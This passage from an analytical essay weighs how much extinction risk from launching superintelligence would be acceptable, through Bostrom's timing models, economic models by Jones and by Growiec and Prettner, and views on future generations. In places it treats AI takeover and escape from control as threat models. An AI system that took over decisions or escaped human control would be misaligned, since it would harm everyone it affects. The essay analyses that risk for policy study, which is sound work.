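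The 20% does not depend on the initial risk, and it hardly depends on how good the future would be. Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above m/(m + k), because waiting would still improve people's chances of reaching it. Bostrom's full formula, which includes the years before the launch, replaces m in the numerator with m0 − m1 and lowers the answer slightly, to 19%. When k is zero, it gives 97% again, so the headline figure is the special case in which waiting does not reduce the risk. Binder (2021) had already worked out a similar trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, with a background hazard of existential catastrophe in place of ordinary deaths.

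The table shows Bostrom's optimal delays for various starting risks. The last column, calculated from his formula, shows how low the risk should be before people stop waiting.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 99% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never | 97% |
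| 0.1% | At once | At once | At once | At once | 58 years | 93% |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 36 years | 69% |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

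Long delays make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk falls fast, people need not wait long, and if it hardly falls, they gain little by waiting and may as well launch superintelligence, even with a 50% chance of extinction.

The acceptable risk therefore depends mostly on k, and nobody knows what k is. It may not even be a steady rate, since researchers could make no progress on safety for years and then suddenly solve the problem. If the formula were used as a regulation, it would also allow developers to take more risk the less they achieved in safety research, so a company could loosen its own limit by neglecting that research.

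### What moves the answer

The 97% depends heavily on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, which means that people value each year 3% less than the one before. At that rate, 1,400 expected years count as about 33, and 40 years count as 18. By his formula, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the optimal delay, mainly where safety improves slowly. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With progress of 10% a year, the optimal wait grows only from 9.4 years to 11.3.

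A better quality of life after the launch shortens the wait. If life is twice as good, the 29-year wait disappears and the 11.3-year wait shrinks to 6.7 years. Further improvements make less and less difference, because people already care mainly about reaching that life. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, since impatient people don't want to put off the better life.

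People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, although their expected lifespan would be the same. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics, on which 35 times as many years are worth about 14 times as much. This favors slightly more caution. With the discount rate and the doubled quality of life included, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is 21%. If the risk falls by 50% a year, it is about 4% at launch.

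The curve is the weakest part of this calculation. Health economists estimated it from choices about ordinary lifespans, and it may not hold for lives of 1,400 years. If people's desire for more life levels off after a century or two, the calculation overstates the risk they would accept for a longer life. Regulators face the same problem when they extend an F-N line from fifty deaths to eight billion.

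Bostrom considers giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off, as many policy analysts do. This generally favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are less able to wait and the poor and miserable have less to lose. The main exception is the idea that a life is complete at about seventy and gains little from further years. On that view, superintelligence should come much later, because the young have the stronger claim and a failed launch could deprive them of a full life.

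He rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. Even under present conditions, many old people want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that life does not lose its value at seventy, but little evidence about whether someone would risk the next ten years for a chance of another thousand.

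### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom expects safety progress to be uneven, rather than reducing the risk at the steady rate assumed so far, with a burst once developers have a finished system to work on. Until then, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will work on the finished one. Afterwards they can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up the research.

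He assumes that the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and at 2% a year from then on. The first two periods together cut the risk roughly in half. If the system were available today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the launch would go ahead at a risk of about 10%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 or 4.1 years, depending on how quickly research slows down. At 80% or more, it would be 6.3 years.

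Two of these answers, 1.3 and 6.3 years, are also the points at which Bostrom assumes that progress slows. This follows from the launch rule, because fast progress makes waiting worthwhile and the acceptable risk jumps once it ends. The case for a brief pause therefore depends on a guess that fast progress will end soon. If researchers kept learning quickly from the finished system for ten years, the same reasoning would support a much longer pause.

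His idea that a pause does most good late is more persuasive, since researchers would probably learn more from a year studying the actual system than from a year studying its predecessors. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and even finds that it can be worth speeding up development to reach this late stage sooner.

In practice nobody would know the starting risk. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which developers test the system from time to time, and the chance that it fails a test equals its actual risk. The developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

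Bostrom is warier of a prohibition than of a pause by a leading developer, which would end on its own when competitors caught up. A ban with an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, and an international ban could tempt countries to cheat. If computers and algorithms kept improving during a ban, AI might advance explosively once it ended. A ban meant to be temporary could also become permanent, because the people in charge might always find a reason to wait a little longer.

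He concedes that a rule permitting superintelligence only once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but thinks the criteria would be hard to specify precisely enough. His own work supports this, because a regulator applying m/(m + k) would need to know both the current risk and how fast it was falling.

### Objections and replies

The 97% figure drew much of the criticism. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom answered that the figure shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, on the stated assumptions, and not that such a risk is acceptable. The simple model omits much that matters, so he went on to build others, and in the paper he disclaims support for any particular policy. He is right about this, but he invited the misreading by heading the table of results "Acceptable AI-risk".

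A more damaging objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at the launch. A critic pointed out that, on the simple model, this makes a 97% chance that everyone dies no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. The objection also applies to the lower figures from the later models. On this measure, launching at a 20% risk is equivalent to killing 1.6 billion people to lengthen the lives of the remaining 6.4 billion.

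Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. He added that the lottery would have very unequal results, which some people consider bad in itself. The first reply has some force, although a government that lifts a prohibition does more than stand aside. The second is odd, because it implies that the gamble is better for leaving no survivors if it fails. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations would count that against the gamble, since the survivors of the lottery could rebuild.

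Other critics objected to leaving out future people. They said that a calculation that is indifferent to extinction, as long as people now alive do well out of the bet, will favour gambling with the species. Bostrom agreed that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He regards it as one part of a plausible morality and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that voters and governments care far more about their living citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. They do, but they don't ignore the future completely, since governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries.

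Even a small concern for future generations greatly changes the result. In the example with a starting risk of 50%, the chance of living through a successful launch is highest if the launch comes after nine years, and it declines slowly with further delay. If people would give up a tenth of that chance for the sake of later generations, they could wait 19 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk at launch from 20% to about 7%.

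Critics also called the 1,400 years arbitrary. Lowering the number would change the best time to launch, but raising it would barely matter, because m/(m + k) already assumes that success is worth far more than the years before it. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, Bostrom's formula would put the best time to launch at a risk of about 7%, again with k at 10%. The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life, which is far from certain if the treatments are expensive or a few people control them.

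Some of the same benefits might come without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a very safe launch. If the background hazard were a tenth of today's, the acceptable risk in the earlier example would fall from about 20% to about 2%. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and critics thought this a serious gap in a paper that models safety progress so carefully. The gap matters especially if a prohibition covers only superintelligence, because researchers could still use weaker AI to develop drugs. Bostrom doubts that this would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. He also thinks that AI just short of superintelligence could make the world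 more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons.

The surgery analogy also has a gap, since patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation and may refuse for reasons unrelated to life expectancy. People want their children to have good lives and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he expects it roughly to cancel out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. This covers affection between people alive today but not the wish for humanity to go on.

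Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects to this omission most strongly. Bostrom's paper shocked him, partly because Bostrom had long been a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse to take seriously the question of what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of the paper could answer that these people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he isn't prepared to accept it when the prospect of a longer life comes with a 95% chance that everyone dies. He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

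Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse in case anyone attacks the message that the world should hurry, which is what Häggström expects readers to take from the paper. Bostrom can then say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a philosopher is responsible for what he chooses to study first, especially if the work he postpones may come too late. The accusation is partly unfair, because the 95% case Häggström singles out arises only where waiting does not improve safety, and Bostrom states his restriction to existing people in the subtitle. But "swift to harbor" is advice about what the world should do, and Bostrom reached it without counting anyone not yet born.

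## Economic growth set against extinction

Bostrom counted the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life. Economists have similarly asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking to make everyone much richer. To answer this, they need a common unit for survival and consumption (the goods and services people use), which they take from the way governments already value safety.

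### The price of a year of life

Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so economists say that these people value a life at $10 million. American agencies use about that figure when they write safety rules. A 40-year-old American has perhaps 40 years left, which makes each year worth about $250,000. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) compares this with average consumption of about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

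A year of life can be worth more than everything a person buys in it because the last dollars matter much less than the first. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility and measure how steep it is with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much from an extra dollar. With a coefficient of 2 he gets a quarter as much, and with 3 an eighth. The coefficient also describes attitudes to gambling, since a person who gets little from extra money has little reason to risk what he already has.

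It follows that life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, because each extra dollar adds less to their well-being while each extra year of life is better. A rich society therefore has more reason to be careful than a poor one.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a rate g for each year it runs, but also has a probability δ of killing everyone in each of those years. A planner who wants total well-being to be as high as possible has to decide when to switch it off. If v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, the planner should keep the AI running until

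v = g / δ

Suppose running the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year. Since v is 6 today, the risk from another year is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so running the AI for that year is worthwhile. But v rises as people get richer, and once it reaches 10, the loss equals the gain.

The coefficient of risk aversion determines how rich people must become before that happens. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, then v is 6 + log c with a coefficient of 1 (log utility), and 7c − 1 with a coefficient of 2. With log utility, v reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years. By then the total risk has reached 33%. The planner would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a two-in-three chance of that rise in consumption, which is roughly as large as the gap between the poorest countries and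 the United States.

With a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when consumption has risen by 27% and the total risk is 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year costs 12% of consumption and gains only 10%, so the planner stops at once in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures and that the range of plausible risks surely includes both. Someone with log utility therefore cannot tell from this model whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or none.

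The rule would also be odd as a regulation, because it can allow more total risk when the AI's yearly risk is lower. If the yearly risk of extinction were 0.5%, a planner with log utility would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction over that period.

### Why infinite wealth may be worth little

When the coefficient is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. With a coefficient of 2, Jones's formula for a year's well-being is 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. With a coefficient of 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the most life could improve is a twelfth.

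Jones uses this in a second model, which is closer to the decision to lift a prohibition. The planner either adopts the AI, with a one-off risk that everyone dies immediately, or carries on with ordinary growth of 2% a year. If infinite consumption raised well-being from 6 to 7, and well-being would otherwise stay at 6, the break-even risk would be one in seven, or 14%. But on his assumptions about how people discount the future, ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway, so the break-even risk is 7.1%.

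AI may lengthen lives as well as increase wealth. Jones also considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the break-even risk in each case.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
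| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the tolerable risk so much because they are, in Jones's words, "in the same units" as extinction. Extra years keep their value even when extra wealth is nearly worthless. Most of the effect comes from simple arithmetic. Jones discounts future years at 1% on top of the death rate, which AI is assumed to cut from 1% to 0.5%. A life is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, without AI and 1/0.015, or about 67 years, with it. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about 50 years, so the extra years alone would justify a 25% risk. Bostrom's 97% comes from the same kind of calculation with a far longer life.

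Jones also tries a discount rate low enough that the distant future counts for nearly as much as the present. Without longer lives, the break-even risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1% with a coefficient of 2 and 0.9% with a coefficient of 3. With longer lives, it rises to 91% in both cases. The 91% figure deserves little weight because births stay the same in this calculation while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever and nearly all the value lies in the additional people. In another example, with the same number of births each year and no perpetual growth, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

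In these models, the planner cannot wait for a safer AI. Jones says that delay may be best while the risk can still fall, and that his calculations apply once it can fall no further. The models would therefore be most useful near the end of a prohibition, when more safety research could do little more to reduce the risk.

### Paying to lower the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks what society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk, although he does not claim that this was the right amount.

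His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even with such a poor return, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people cared about one further generation the size of their own, the best policy would be to spend 29.5% of GDP each year.

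Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford, Jones said he could not give an exact number but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

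With a life valued at $10 million, Jones's formula recommends enormous spending against a 1% risk of extinction. If the initial risk were 0.1% and the other baseline figures stayed the same, it would recommend spending nothing, because the money could achieve too little. Russell's limit, by contrast, is 100,000 times lower than 0.1%, and the British ALARP rule would require an operator to keep spending past the point where costs and benefits balance.

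### A planner who accepts almost nothing

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their view, growth can explode only if such an AI also takes over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The planner therefore has to choose between growth of 1.75% a year with people in charge and perhaps 30% under an AI that may not share human goals.

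In their preferred case, with a coefficient of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, which is a slip; the table and later discussion both give 0.28%.) If extinction were certain, the planner would still choose the AI as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the risk kept growing along with consumption, the planner would never choose the AI.

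They also consider an AI that begins with good goals but cannot correct them when circumstances change. If this defect would lead to extinction after 50 years, the planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance that the AI had it, along with a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction.

With a coefficient of 2, the tolerated one-off risk falls to between about 1 and 13 in a million, and it is below 1 in 100,000 in 14 of the 20 combinations of growth and discount rates tested. With a coefficient of 1.5, the lowest tolerated risk is about 1 in 2,000. With log utility and the preferred values for the other parameters, the tolerated risk rises to 45%. With a coefficient of 0.7, the planner would in many cases accept any risk short of certain extinction.

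Growiec and Prettner calculate willingness to pay only for log utility, because a more risk-averse planner would give up almost everything to avoid the risk. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. That share comes out of the income that a successful AI would provide, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. At 30% growth, people who kept only an eighth of their income would be back at today's level within seven years. To avoid even a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after 50 years, the planner would give up more than 10% of consumption.

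### Where the strictness comes from

Jones uses the same family of utility curves as Growiec and Prettner, but with a coefficient of 2, his planner accepts about a 5% risk of extinction and theirs accepts about one in 100,000. Different growth rates explain little of this gap, since Jones's planner accepts only 7.1% even with infinite growth. Most of the gap comes from the different values they place on a year of life.

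Jones adjusts his curve so that a year of life is always worth six times yearly consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set the value of life to zero at bare subsistence. Their published figures can be reproduced only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which for an American would put subsistence at around a dollar a year. Raising the coefficient on their curve then also raises the value of life enormously. The table shows this effect for a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%. The last column gives the tolerated risk recalculated with Jones's value of a life-year and the rest of their model unchanged.

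| Coefficient | Value of a life-year in their model, in years of consumption | Risk tolerated in their model | Risk tolerated if a life-year is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 8% |

At 430 times annual consumption, a year of an American's life would be worth about $17 million. No agency values life at close to that much, and people who did would rarely risk driving. The claim that "realistic" risk aversion rules out nearly all existential risk therefore depends on an implausibly high value of life. The finding on willingness to pay is more robust, because even with a life-year worth only six times annual consumption, a planner with log utility would give up about 80% of consumption to avoid the 10% risk.

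Jones's curves give implausible results at low levels of consumption. With a coefficient of 2, well-being turns negative once consumption falls below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With a coefficient of 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Taken literally, the curves that make his planner cautious imply that a large part of humanity would be better off dead. Log utility avoids this, since life keeps its value down to about $100 a year, but it also leads the planner to accept almost any risk for infinite wealth. None of these curves gives believable values for a year of life in both rich and poor countries while also keeping the planner from taking extreme risks for wealth.

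The true coefficient may change as people get richer. Economists estimate it from ordinary behaviour, such as how people spread their spending over time, and nobody has observed people choosing between their present lives and a gamble for 55 times the income. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a person's willingness to spread spending may be a poor guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction, which they call "uncharted territory". Yet raising the coefficient from 1 to 2, both well within the disputed range, lowers Jones's answer from 35% to 4.9%.

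### One person's death and everyone's

These models take a value of life estimated from small risks to separate people and apply it to the risk of everyone dying together. Like Bostrom's simple model, they treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Jones concedes that many people feel the two are different, which could justify accepting less risk.

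*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) offers a reason for the difference. People who care only about themselves have no reason to distinguish their own deaths from human extinction. People who care about their descendants do, because their children can outlive them but cannot survive extinction. In the paper's model, when births in a family line exactly replace deaths, the ordinary death rate drops out of the calculation and only the risk of extinction counts.

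That undermines the most striking result in Jones's paper, a tolerable risk of 25% to 30%. The result assumes that births continue at the same rate when people live longer, so there are more people. If births fell enough to keep population growth unchanged, longer lives would add nothing to his planner's total, and the tolerable risk would drop back to between 2% and 5%. This treats a grandmother's extra years as interchangeable with those of the child who would otherwise have been born. Few families would agree, but a planner who counts her extra years as a gain has to explain why they matter more than the child's.

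## Future generations and the dangers of waiting

Growiec and Prettner count future generations only as descendants whom people alive today care about. The impersonal view counts them for their own sake, including people who would exist only if humanity survived. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference this makes by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, whereas extinction would also prevent all those later lives.

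Counting future generations makes a small risk of extinction look much worse. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on this planet. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an average loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today are counted. Some of Bostrom's other estimates assume that people could also settle other galaxies or run minds on computers. These are so large that even a 10^-30 chance of extinction would mean an average loss of trillions of lives. Taken literally, that would rule out everyday actions such as crossing a street.

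Counting future people greatly changes how long a prohibition should last, so anyone deciding its length has to consider them. Häggström has come to think that future lives are an impractical detour in arguing about AI, since AI threatens to kill people who are already alive. That is fair if the aim is to persuade people to worry.

### How much delay one percentage point is worth

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that safety matters far more than speed in settling space, even though delay would forfeit many potential lives. Bostrom estimated that if 10 billion people could live around each of the 10^13 stars in our local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would forfeit more than 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last billions of years, while the delays people can affect last years or decades, so even a slight change in the chance of settling them outweighs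 a change in the date. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

If the future would contain a billion good years, losing 10 million of them to delay would remove 1% of its value, the same expected loss as from a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing all of it. A longer future would justify a longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

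A shorter future would justify less delay. If humanity could expect only a million more years, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10,000 years. Discounting has an even larger effect, since a planner who valued each year 1% less than the one before would wait only about one year for the same reduction, however long the future might last.

The calculation also assumes that humanity would be fairly safe afterwards. *High risk, low reward*, a summary of an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, points out that a persistently high risk makes later centuries less valuable, because people are less likely to reach them. At a constant 0.1% chance of extinction per year, humanity could expect to last 1,000 years, and lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth about ten years of delay.

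Bostrom's figure of 10 million years therefore holds only if the present danger is temporary, an idea known as the "time of perils". In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) acknowledge Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted this without a strong defence, and they offer an economic reason to believe it. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to consumption, as Jones also argues, so they spend more on safety. The risk may therefore rise at first and then fall. Superintelligence might also end the dangerous period, if it were safe and helped people control other threats. Because of that possibility, the impersonal view does not recommend a permanent ban.

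### A threshold for the species

Binder's 2021 model has the same launch threshold as Bostrom's, m/(m + k), where k is the yearly rate of safety progress. But in Binder's model, m is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe while the prohibition lasts. Unlike Bostrom's m, it excludes ordinary deaths, because new generations replace the people who die.

This makes the acceptable risk much lower. With k at 10%, individual mortality of 2.5% a year gave a threshold of 20%. An existential hazard of 0.1% a year gives 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and a hazard of 0.01% gives about 0.1%. The table shows how the threshold varies with both rates.

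| Existential hazard per year while waiting | k = 1% | k = 10% | k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Suppose launching today would carry a 20% risk, with a hazard of 0.1% a year and k at 10%. Someone who cared only about people now alive would launch at once. On the impersonal view, the best time to launch is in 30 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 1%. Waiting would expose humanity to a 3% risk of some other catastrophe, but would raise its overall chance of survival from 80% to 96%. Roughly half the people alive today would die before the launch.

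As before, the threshold is the same whether 10^16 future people are at stake or vastly more. But it does fall if superintelligence would remove only some of the other dangers. If superintelligence made life no better and halved a hazard of 0.1%, the threshold would be about 0.5%, and if it left the hazard unchanged, there would be no reason to accept any risk. Superintelligence might even increase the hazard. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create. If so, even an obedient superintelligence could leave humanity less safe.

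A government may also use a different m from the one that suits humanity. If it expects a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it, it would launch at a risk of 9% under the rule. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could do harm by making the system safe enough for a selfish government to launch but not safe enough for the world. But in his model that government would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 9%, so the technique does harm only if somebody would otherwise have stopped the government, or if safety would have improved a great deal before it acted.

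### How dangerous is the world without superintelligence?

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the total risk at one in six. His estimates for individual risks were one in ten for unaligned AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in 10,000 for all natural dangers together. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

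Without AI, Ord's figures come to a risk of roughly 8% over the century, or a little under 0.1% a year, which supports a threshold near 1%. But more than half of that 8% comes from his estimates for unforeseen and miscellaneous dangers. These deserve some weight, since someone listing dangers in 1930 would have left out nuclear war, but it is hard to say whether superintelligence would protect people from a danger that nobody can describe.

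Other forecasters are less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 1%. Even with AI included, the superforecasters' figure works out at about 0.013% a year, which puts the threshold at about 0.13%. Ord's estimate is higher partly because he also counted permanent collapse and other disasters that leave survivors. A good record at predicting elections or wars may also be a poor guide to how well someone predicts extinction, since no one has a track record on that question.

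Only natural hazards have a long record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper limit of one in 870,000 per year for the risk they pose, based on past natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have lasted. If people could eliminate every man-made danger, the launch threshold would fall to about one in 87,000, again with k at 10%. Nearly all the danger of waiting is therefore man-made, and governments can act to reduce it.

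Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless argue that slowing technology down is usually the wrong way to protect humanity. A world that stopped at today's level of technology would keep facing today's dangers until it succumbed to one of them. Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage.

This argument is weaker when applied to a ban on superintelligence. It assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together, whereas a ban would hold back one and leave vaccines and disease detection free to advance. It also concerns dangers that last as long as a stage of technology does. If the danger comes from a single experiment, running it sooner does not make it safer, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves point out. Superintelligence involves both kinds of danger, but the risk that it escapes control at launch is much more like the risk from a single experiment.

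A ban would also affect the risk of war. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that if the United States came close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. A ban that both countries trusted would remove that incentive. Estimates of nuclear risk made during an AI race may therefore overstate the danger of waiting under a ban, though a dispute over cheating could raise the risk again.

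### A prohibition that fails or never ends

The ban can itself be a danger. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that it breaks down and a careless project launches superintelligence with a 50% risk of catastrophe. That adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the danger of waiting, five times a background hazard of 0.1%. With k at 10%, the acceptable risk from a careful launch rises from 1% to about 5%.

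The chance of a breakdown could therefore matter more than war and pandemics combined, and it could grow. Bostrom points out that if hardware and algorithms kept improving, dangerous models might eventually run on consumer computers, which no government could police. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the key obstacle to an international agreement is verifying that each side is complying.

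A government that expects its ban to fail has a reason to accept more risk from a careful project, but it has a stronger reason to improve enforcement. If it cut the yearly chance of the ban failing to 0.1%, the threshold would return to about 1.5%. Developers could also easily abuse the argument by claiming that they must launch now because someone worse is about to. A regulator would want evidence that the rival exists and of how careless it is.

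Bostrom fears that a global regime able to enforce a ban effectively could turn totalitarian. He also gives two reasons why its leaders might keep extending the ban without meaning to make it permanent. People tend to put off something immediately unpleasant, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. And if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally prevent endless delay, so he worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

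A permanent ban on superintelligence could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because the definition includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The size of that loss is disputable. The calculations in *Astronomical Waste* imply that humanity would lose nearly all of its potential value if it never left the solar system. But superintelligence may not be necessary for space travel, and people who remained on Earth could live well for a very long time.

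The ban would also have to be impossible to reverse. By Bostrom's estimate, keeping it for 1,000 years too long would be as bad as adding a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk. On the impersonal view, a foolish delay of several centuries hardly matters unless another disaster happens during it. The far greater danger is a regime that could prevent anyone from ever changing the policy. That is a good reason to write review dates into the ban and limit the powers of the body that enforces it, but a weak reason to launch superintelligence early.

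### Aaronson's 2%

In *Should GPT exist?*, a 2023 blog post, Aaronson described the "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström presents Aaronson as tolerating this 2% risk in order to be saved from other dangers, but Aaronson originally accepted it for the sake of knowledge, such as the true theory of quantum gravity.

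In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson wrote that even before AI he put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. He gave about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". He was working on safety at OpenAI at the time.

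A 2% limit is plausible under the timing model, which gives that threshold when k is 10% and the other dangers amount to about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. But Aaronson compares developing AI with not developing it, and a temporary prohibition would give up only part of the protection AI might offer against those dangers. If they came to 10% over a century, a 20-year delay would expose humanity to about two percentage points of additional risk. Aaronson and Häggström disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about how much risk is acceptable. Aaronson estimates the entire risk from AI at only about 2%, so even perfect safety research could barely offset the risk added by the delay. Häggström puts the risk from AI in double digits, in which case the same delay could easily be worthwhile.

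Aaronson has since changed his view somewhat. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of that name, he wrote that they had seen further ahead than he had and that the least he could do was update his views.

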